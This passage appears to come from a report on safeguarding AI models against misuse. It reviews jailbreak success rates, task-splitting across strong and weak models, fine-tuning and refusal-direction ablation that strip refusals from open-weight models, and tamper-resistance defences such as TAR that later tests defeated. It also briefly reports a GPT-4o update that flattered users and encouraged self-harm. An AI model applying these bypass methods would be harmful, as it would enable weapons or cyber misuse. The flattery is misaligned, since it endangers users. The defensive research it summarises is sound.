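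In one comparison, more capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks, although some people had expected the problem to shrink as models became clever enough to see what an attacker was doing. The Institute took attacks from a public competition it had run with the company Gray Swan, and compared each model's resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a standard benchmark of capability. The correlation was positive but weak, at about 0.31. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight line fitted to the data accounted for just under a tenth of the variation in robustness. Using that line to predict a model's robustness would typically give an error only 5 per cent smaller than guessing the average every time.

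The figure compares models whose developers put very different amounts of work into defence, so it cannot show whether making a model more capable, and changing nothing else, would help it resist attack. The models in the Institute's report also date from October 2025 or earlier. The figure still shows that a high capability score is poor evidence of security. Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment, including extra training for robustness as well as classifiers.

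A good refusal rate can be misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable Chinese open-weight model, for the research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that needed no machine-learning expertise succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every field. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

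The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The quickest reused, unchanged, a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. The testers were professionals, so a beginner might need longer for the other two attacks, but copying a published jailbreak takes little skill. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates DeepSeek had made to the model's safeguards had not fixed a publicly known weakness. Since the Institute found that robustness depends on investment, their test is better evidence about this model than about the limits of training. Buyers and regulators would still have learned almost nothing about the model's security from its perfect score on direct requests.

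### What good intentions cannot settle

Even perfect training would not solve the problem in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, where the prompt omits what makes the help harmful. A nurse and a poisoner can ask about the lethal dose of a drug in identical words. People can also lie about who they are. One attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on an invented identity with special authorisation and succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. A better model would be more suspicious of such a claim but could not check whether it was true.

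Much knowledge has both good and bad uses, so refusing has a cost too. Let p be the share of people asking a question who mean harm, H the harm that an answer would add in the hands of one of them, and B its benefit to each honest person. If the model cannot tell them apart, refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when

pH > (1 − p)B

If one asker in 1,000 means harm, refusing everyone is justified only when the harm from helping that person is more than 999 times the benefit of helping a harmless asker. A question about the lethal dose of a common drug probably fails this test, since a poisoner could look it up and the answer adds little harm. Detailed coaching on a biological weapon passes easily, so a model can refuse it to everyone without knowing who is asking. This is a good reply to the objection that a model can't verify identity, but only for the gravest requests. The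 UK AI Security Institute similarly suggests that fields with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without disrupting legitimate uses.

Splitting a project into parts is harder to defend against, because each part may pass the test. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, consider an attacker who at every step can choose a prompt and which of several models to send it to. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. The attacker gives the innocent part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the malicious part to a weak model that does not.

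One of their experiments used 300 tasks, each calling for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never produced one. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded about 3 per cent of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time, although Claude wrote only ordinary, secure code and nobody jailbroke it. Claude's marginal risk, measured as the increase in the success rate, was therefore about 40 percentage points.

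The size of the effect depends on which model is paired with Claude. The success rate of Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, rose from 24 per cent alone to 50 per cent with Claude's help, while that of the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25 to 31 per cent. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the programs and used tasks that Claude had generated, so the exact rates may not hold for real software. The models are also old, but in the study success generally rose as either model in the pair improved.

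Splitting a task within a single well-guarded model achieved much less. When Jones and colleagues gave both parts to the same Claude model, the success rate was between 0 and 3 per cent, because the model still refused the malicious part. They note the broader argument by Glukhov and colleagues (2023) that a single censored model can solve every part of some malicious tasks because each part is harmless. The code experiment tests a different case, in which an unguarded model is available for the part that reveals the malicious purpose.

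Defenders of training can reply that the method works only if the difficult part of the task looks innocent. Writing a secure file-upload program does, but some of the hardest steps towards a biological weapon may be suspicious in themselves, and a model that refuses to help with them could stop the project. Someone also has to know how to divide the work, but Jones and colleagues got a weak model to do this automatically for some tasks, so we can't rely on attackers not knowing how.

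Another reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if it only delays misuse. The Institute points out that any given capability becomes cheaper to build over time, so determined people will eventually find it in some unprotected system. Strong defences on the most capable models can delay this and give others time to prepare, a period the Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". In the code experiment, however, the attacker needed only legitimate help from the strong model, and the developer was offering that help to everyone.

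A classifier that reads the same prompt as the model can't identify the nurse or recognise one innocent part of a plot any better than the model can. The developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as a customer's verified identity or the other requests from the same account. Even an account's full history may not expose the plot if the attacker uses the account only for the innocent parts and runs the weak model on their own computer for the rest.

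## Deciding whether to release the weights

In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, the attacker needed a second model that would add the malicious part without anyone monitoring it. Open-weight releases supply such models. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge how much harm the model could do without most of its safeguards, because nobody can take the release back.

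### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the safeguards around a hosted model fail once the weights are public. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, using computers the developer cannot monitor.

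The developer also loses the chance to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month.

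Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Open models often pass through several parties before they reach a user. Any of these parties can add harmful behaviour, and it is hard to tell afterwards who was responsible.

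Hardware requirements still stop some people from running open models. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the requirements of one leading open model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, "brutal", with a minimum of 217 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But this obstacle shrinks with time. According to *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

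### Why fine-tuning removes refusals so cheaply

A model acquires most of its knowledge in its main training, from trillions of tokens of text, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Safety training is much smaller and mainly changes when the model uses what it knows, so a little further training can reverse that change. This account fits the studies that Ri and colleagues cite, in which the first few tokens of an answer largely determined whether the model refused.

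An attacker gets useful help from a model with probability *c* × *a*, where *c* is the chance that the model complies with a harmful request and *a* is the chance that its answer is correct when it complies. Safety training lowers *c* but leaves *a* almost unchanged. Suppose *a* is 60 per cent and safety training has brought *c* down to 1 per cent, so that 0.6 per cent of requests succeed. If fine-tuning then raises *c* to 95 per cent but damages the model enough to lower *a* to 54 per cent, about 51 per cent of requests succeed, roughly 85 times as many as before.

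In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo a model's safety training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and others reported that refusal depends largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Someone with the weights can suppress that pattern without fine-tuning.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tampering works on more recent models. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had added defences against tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings (7,560 trials in all) and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

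The researchers excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent. Without that limit, the search could select models that comply with every request but have very little knowledge. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent when they maximised harmfulness alone.

Harmfulness here means the average score on StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests with an automated judge. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A model that refuses everything scores about 0. Vague answers to every request can produce the same average as detailed answers to some of them, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of requests succeeded.

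Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 across the models, close to the 0.84 average of the most effective attack, so an attacker would not have needed to choose the method carefully. In a separate test with 30 trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta, reached 0.93 after training on only 64 examples. The smaller version with 8 billion weights had scored 0.83 under the same type of attack.

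The judge rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it would work, and small models know much less than the leading ones. The scores are therefore good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the resulting models are dangerous. After tampering, the Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions refused about as often as those without that training, but tended to score higher because their answers were better. A more capable model is likely to be more useful to an attacker for the same reason.

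Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after this training, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues again kept the worst setting they found, so a company adapting a model to its own work would usually weaken refusals less. The company should still retest the model's refusals afterwards, because the original developer's results no longer apply.

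### Fine-tuning on a hosted service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private copy and runs it on its own computers. The customer can then damage the model's refusals much as someone with the weights of an open model can, but the developer keeps most of its other controls.

The developer can screen the training data, but Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which specially designed data passed the screening and still made the model harmful. In one of their own tests on open models, a short training run produced scores as high as 0.56 even though only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful.

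Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 training examples, 100 of them harmful, and an employee reads 50 at random. The chance that the employee sees no harmful example is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. A classifier can check all 5,000, but it will miss examples that look harmless individually. Testers can also check the finished model, but the customer may have trained it to misbehave only in response to a signal that the testers do not know.

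The developer can also mix its own safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data, or try to repair the model afterwards. It can do neither with published weights, because it no longer controls the fine-tuning. More importantly, the developer can still filter the customised model's answers, keep records of its use and shut it down. It is safest to assume that a customer can remove the model's refusals, and to offer fine-tuning only where these three controls would be enough on their own.

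### Training the model for harm before release

A developer who publishes weights has no such controls, so testing the model's refusals before release reveals little about the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that recent open releases had been judged by such tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be harmful, as a determined attacker might.

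The researchers first chose to imitate an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than a lone individual with a downloaded copy, and the researchers gave it OpenAI's own training methods.

The first round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. The researchers then trained it further in two fields. For biology, they let it browse the web and trained it on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles like those in student competitions.

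OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions OpenAI needed the results to answer. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, OpenAI's own danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

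The training made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The retrained version remained well below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, on one test and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, one of the best open models at the time.

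Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The model solved slightly more professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of five simulated networks, each of which required a sequence of steps. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up too early, which more practice at hacking does not fix. Repeated attempts could partly make up for these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

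OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added in biology, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools. The absolute result, however, could understate what an attacker could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple and that an attacker might gain more by restoring biological texts OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested the model with 2025 methods, and anyone who kept a copy can apply better ones later. A developer should therefore leave a larger margin below its danger threshold than it would for a hosted model,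 which it can withdraw.

### How the baseline has moved

Wallace and colleagues asked developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small advances add up over a series of releases. Open models have become much more capable in cybersecurity since then.

In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before it. Neither the safeguards nor the price was much of an obstacle. One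 long run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. Irregular, an AI security company, ran it on 13 multi-stage attack simulations, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular's simulations differ from OpenAI's, so the two results do not measure the improvement since gpt-oss exactly. But a developer who used the open models of 2025 as a baseline today would greatly overstate how much cyber capability a new release adds. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its results, so biology needs its own new comparison.

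The baseline can also be described by how long ago closed models reached the same level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day for every day without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

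Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated in the summer that the gap had narrowed to four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have not released, so the gap to the strongest existing models is probably larger.

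In cybersecurity, this lag gives defenders perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can run a model as capable as today's best hosted ones without safeguards. Publishing the weights of a frontier model removes that period, while publishing those of a model six months behind may add very little to what attackers already have.

### Weighing openness against irreversibility

Much independent research on AI safety depends on open weights. Hossain and colleagues needed them to run their attacks, and Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outside researchers study a model close to the frontier. Open weights also help with privacy, because an organisation with confidential records can run the model on its own computers and send nothing to the developer. It can also rely on the model staying the same, since no company can alter or withdraw its copy.

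Supporters of openness also want to prevent a few companies from controlling who may use AI and on what terms. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocate's account, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. No company would have offered either group what it needed as a paid service. But these models are small or specialised, and developers could keep publishing such models while withholding the few that exceed a danger threshold. The concern about power is more serious for those few, because whoever hosts the most capable models can stop others from using them.

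Supporters of releasing weights argue that cybersecurity defenders need the same tools as attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly strengthen malicious users. Anthropic had earlier given its own Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Restricted access gave these defenders a head start over attackers, but Anthropic decided who counted as trusted, and small organisations outside the programme could not use the model.

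Defenders gain less from access to the same model as attackers if fixes reach users slowly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A defender with the same model could find the flaw just as quickly but would still have to wait for millions of people to update.

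Because publication is irreversible, a developer needs to estimate separately the harm that would result from being wrong. Suppose testing leaves a 5 per cent chance of an unnoticed dangerous ability that would cause 10 units of harm a month. If the model is hosted and the developer needs a month to find and fix the problem, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 1, or 0.5 units. If the weights are public, the release keeps adding harm until another open model offers the same ability. If that takes six months, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 6, or 3 units, and publication is worthwhile only if openness brings at least 2.5 units more benefit than hosting. The numbers are invented, but they show why the decision depends so much on how long it takes another open model to offer the ability. The calculation counts only marginal harm, so it excludes any harm that continues after the other model arrives.

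A developer can reply that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. This argument is reasonable if the model is only level with the best open-weight models. It is weaker if the model is ahead of them, because a six-month delay may give defenders time to fix a good deal of software.

Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, with limited access first, so that the developer can observe unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. According to Cornelißen, it presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further hardening. It published the weights two weeks later. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between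 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They did not test the version from before the delay, so the hardening may have achieved something. Z.ai can improve the safeguards only in future versions, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it as it is.

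## Building safeguards meant to survive tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still try to make its safeguards hard to remove. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal signals to remove its safeguards, and tamper resistance is how much effort this takes. Researchers usually count that effort in training steps. In each step of fine-tuning, the attacker's software gives the model a small batch of examples, measures the error in its answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

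### Counting steps to failure

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a formal definition. An attack A specifies which weights the attacker trains, by what method and in what size of step. Let θ be the published weights, θₜ the weights after t steps of the attack, L(θₜ) the average error on the attacker's examples, and ε the error at which the attacker has reached the target. Then:

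- steps one attack needs: T(θ, A) = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε
- tamper resistance: T(θ) = the minimum of T(θ, A) over every attack A in a stated set

The expected value averages over chance, such as the order of the training examples. An attack that never reaches ε has an infinite T.

If three attacks need 5,000, 900 and 40 steps, the model's tamper resistance is the minimum, 40, rather than the average, 1,980. Testing another attack can lower this minimum but never raise it, so someone who tests only a few weak attacks will report high resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares such claims with the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools.

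The number of steps can also be a misleading measure of an attack's cost. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance, that prepares a model for later attempts to retrain it. They mainly used it to stop Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from answering questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The training works as follows:

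1. The researchers give the model an ordinary safeguard, which does not yet need to resist tampering. In this case, they train the model until its internal signals on dangerous text resemble random noise.
2. They attack a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning, using a method drawn at random from a set.
3. They measure how well the attacked copy predicts dangerous text, and calculate the change in its weights that would make it do worse.
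4. They apply that change to the original model, along with a correction that keeps its behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
5. They repeat the attack and the correction 750 times.

In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average over attacks A of F(A(θ))) + λ₂ × H(θ)

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, F is low when the attacked model does badly on dangerous text, and H measures the damage to harmless uses. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. It may not be feasible to trace exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

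The choice of F mattered a great deal. An earlier method had rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. By the end of training, the predictions stayed spread out throughout the simulated attack.

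The researchers tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended Llama model scored 70.5 per cent. The TAR model scored 28.1 per cent before any attack and an average of 35.2 per cent after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Models with four other defences averaged between 61 and 66 per cent after the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on general questions outside biology from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

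The average is a poor guide to security, which by the definition above depends only on the best attack. The most successful of the 26 attacks brought the TAR model to 68 per cent, almost the score of the undefended model, and five others brought it above 50 per cent. By that definition, TAR had already failed in its developers' own biosecurity tests. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that it was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning, and expected that later work could easily fix this.

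### Retesting the defended models

Tamirisa and colleagues first posted their work in August 2024 and, according to Qi and colleagues, originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published in 2025, they claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45 per cent. When Qi and colleagues repeated them, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60 per cent. The formal definition averages over random variation between runs, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep only the best result.

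TAR seemed to work largely by making fine-tuning unstable. The first few steps changed the weights so much that they damaged the model, and attacks that avoided this instability succeeded consistently. Qi and colleagues also found that the model regained most of its accuracy on the dangerous questions when they fine-tuned it on the harmless text that TAR's developers had used to preserve its ordinary abilities. Harmless text could hardly have taught the model that dangerous material, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

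An earlier release of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the standard test even though it could still give many of the correct answers. When Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions and read the model's full replies, its score rose above 45 per cent. The later release fixed this weakness but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Hossain and colleagues also included TAR in TamperBench, where they searched for the most damaging settings of each attack. TAR cut the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, from 0.88 for the undefended Llama model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 for general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of the difference, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. The loss of ability may also explain some of the reduction in harmfulness,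 because the judge marks answers for quality as well.

Other defences did no better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models with about 8 billion weights each. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two more reduced the Llama models' general scores below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

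Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and to data that was only 2 per cent harmful. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A company that fine-tunes hosted models for its customers can impose such limits, so such defences may be more useful for hosted models than for the open-weight models for which researchers mainly propose them.

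### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model's knowledge is only suppressed, an attacker may be able to recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

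O'Brien and colleagues first ran a keyword search, which flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. About 92 per cent of the documents passed. The stronger of two filters removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same for most of the training text, but in the last stage of training it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability on general benchmarks.

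The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times as much as the best existing defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful material.

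O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each processor. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the dataset contained only fairly harmless substitutes for weapons knowledge. Building a dangerous dataset would take expertise that many attackers lack. Nobody yet knows how much of this data an attacker would need.

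Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract containing each answer. The filtered models did well. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that people with such a tool could look up the information themselves, so the model would add little. That argument is weaker if the model saves them time, as the chatbots GAO tested did.

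Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, but this did not consistently make their models harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. A developer that filters its training data therefore still needs to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

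All of these experiments used small models and measured biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions. They did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Same answers, different learning speeds

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues questioned whether filtering had made the Deep Ignorance models resistant at all. They argued that the number of steps an attack needs depends partly on how the weights represent the model, and that an attacker can change that representation without changing any of the model's outputs.

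A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Its output, a × b, is currently 1, and the attacker wants to raise it to 2. Each training step adds 0.01 × e × b to a and 0.01 × e × a to b, where e is 2 minus the output.

- If a = 1 and b = 1, one step raises both to 1.01, and the output becomes 1.02.
- If a = 4 and b = 0.25, one step raises a to 4.0025 and b to 0.29, and the output becomes 1.16.

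Both versions give the same output before the attack, but the version with unequal weights initially learns about eight times as fast. The learning speed at the start is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the equal weights and about 16 for the unequal ones.

Language models contain many pairs of weights that affect the output only through their product. Rosati and colleagues multiplied one side of such pairs by a constant and divided the other by it. This takes one pass over those weights and needs no training or data. They then fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered Deep Ignorance model for 293 steps on 1,173 biology questions, and tested them on another 100. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs and the median number of steps to reach 60 per cent accuracy on the training questions.

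| Model | Weights | Steps to 60% | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | Original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rewriting the weights erased the filtered model's advantage on the training questions, where it scored 69.3 per cent against 68.9 per cent for the original unfiltered model. Rewriting could also make the unfiltered model appear more tamper-resistant than the filtered one, even though it had learned from all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once researchers account for this effect.

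The experiment does not establish that much. Unseen questions test knowledge better than questions the model has just practised, and on these the rewritten filtered model was 6 points behind the original unfiltered model, down from almost 15 before the rewriting. With 100 questions and three runs, it is hard to tell whether the remaining difference is real. Rosati and colleagues also sped up the filtered model without trying to speed up the unfiltered one. Since tamper resistance depends on the best attack, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each.

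Rosati and colleagues also used a different attack, training the models briefly on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used 10,000 steps of training on scientific text in *Deep Ignorance*. Training on questions can teach a model test-taking tricks as well as biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the full set of questions. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but Rosati and colleagues used the full set.

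Their mathematical argument is stronger. It shows that removing all the dangerous information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. Their counterexample is a model whose output is a × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always x. If a = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

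A developer therefore cannot assume that a model lacking some knowledge will be slow to learn it. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning (training a finished model to lose particular knowledge) can still slow an attack, but that a guarantee must also account for how the attack changes the weights. In one of their experiments, which compared a single pair of runs, a small model needed 280 steps to recover after unlearning, but only 25 after they rewrote its weights.

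### Attacks without fine-tuning

Some attacks require no fine-tuning, so a defence that makes fine-tuning slower may do nothing to stop them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested two such attacks on models defended with TAR or a similar method. Both attacks were well known and needed few resources, but nobody had systematically tried them against these defences. The attacks raised the success rate from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the test.

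These defences assume that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, but Kuo and colleagues point out that the model has often already learned it. When they included one of the attacks in the safety training, attack success rates fell by 10 to 20 per cent, which would still leave the most vulnerable models easy to break.

### What a credible claim needs

A developer that calls a model tamper-resistant should say which attacks the claim covers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends worst-case tests that cover every way of changing the weights or internal signals, including fine-tuning, direct edits, compression and merging with other models. It notes that current safeguards typically fail against at least one of these methods. A claim about fine-tuning alone can still be useful, as long as the developer does not present it as protection against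 tampering in general.

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with different random seeds and reporting the worst result. Testers should use well-established attack software, because a badly implemented attack can make a weak defence look strong. They also need attacks designed for the defence being tested. Given the results of Rosati and colleagues, these attacks should include rewriting the weights into a form that learns faster, and testers should do the same to the undefended model used for comparison.

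A developer that claims to have *removed* knowledge from a model needs stronger evidence. It should check whether the knowledge reappears when testers change the format of the questions or fine-tune the model on unrelated text. It should also test the model with the missing information in the prompt, since a model that lacks the knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it.

The claim should state how much money, data and expertise the best attack required, as well as how many steps. It should also state how much the defence worsens performance for ordinary users, measured on a broad range of tasks and on harmless questions in the restricted field. An invented example is: "In 40 settings of full and partial fine-tuning, with five runs of each and up to 10,000 steps, no attack raised the biology score above 35 per cent. The undefended model scores 70 per cent. General ability fell by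 1 point. The strongest attack cost $150 and used 24,000 specialist documents. We did not test edited weights or information supplied in the prompt."

Few developers report testing their models with adversarial fine-tuning before release. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of such reports for only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

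## Layering safeguards around a hosted model

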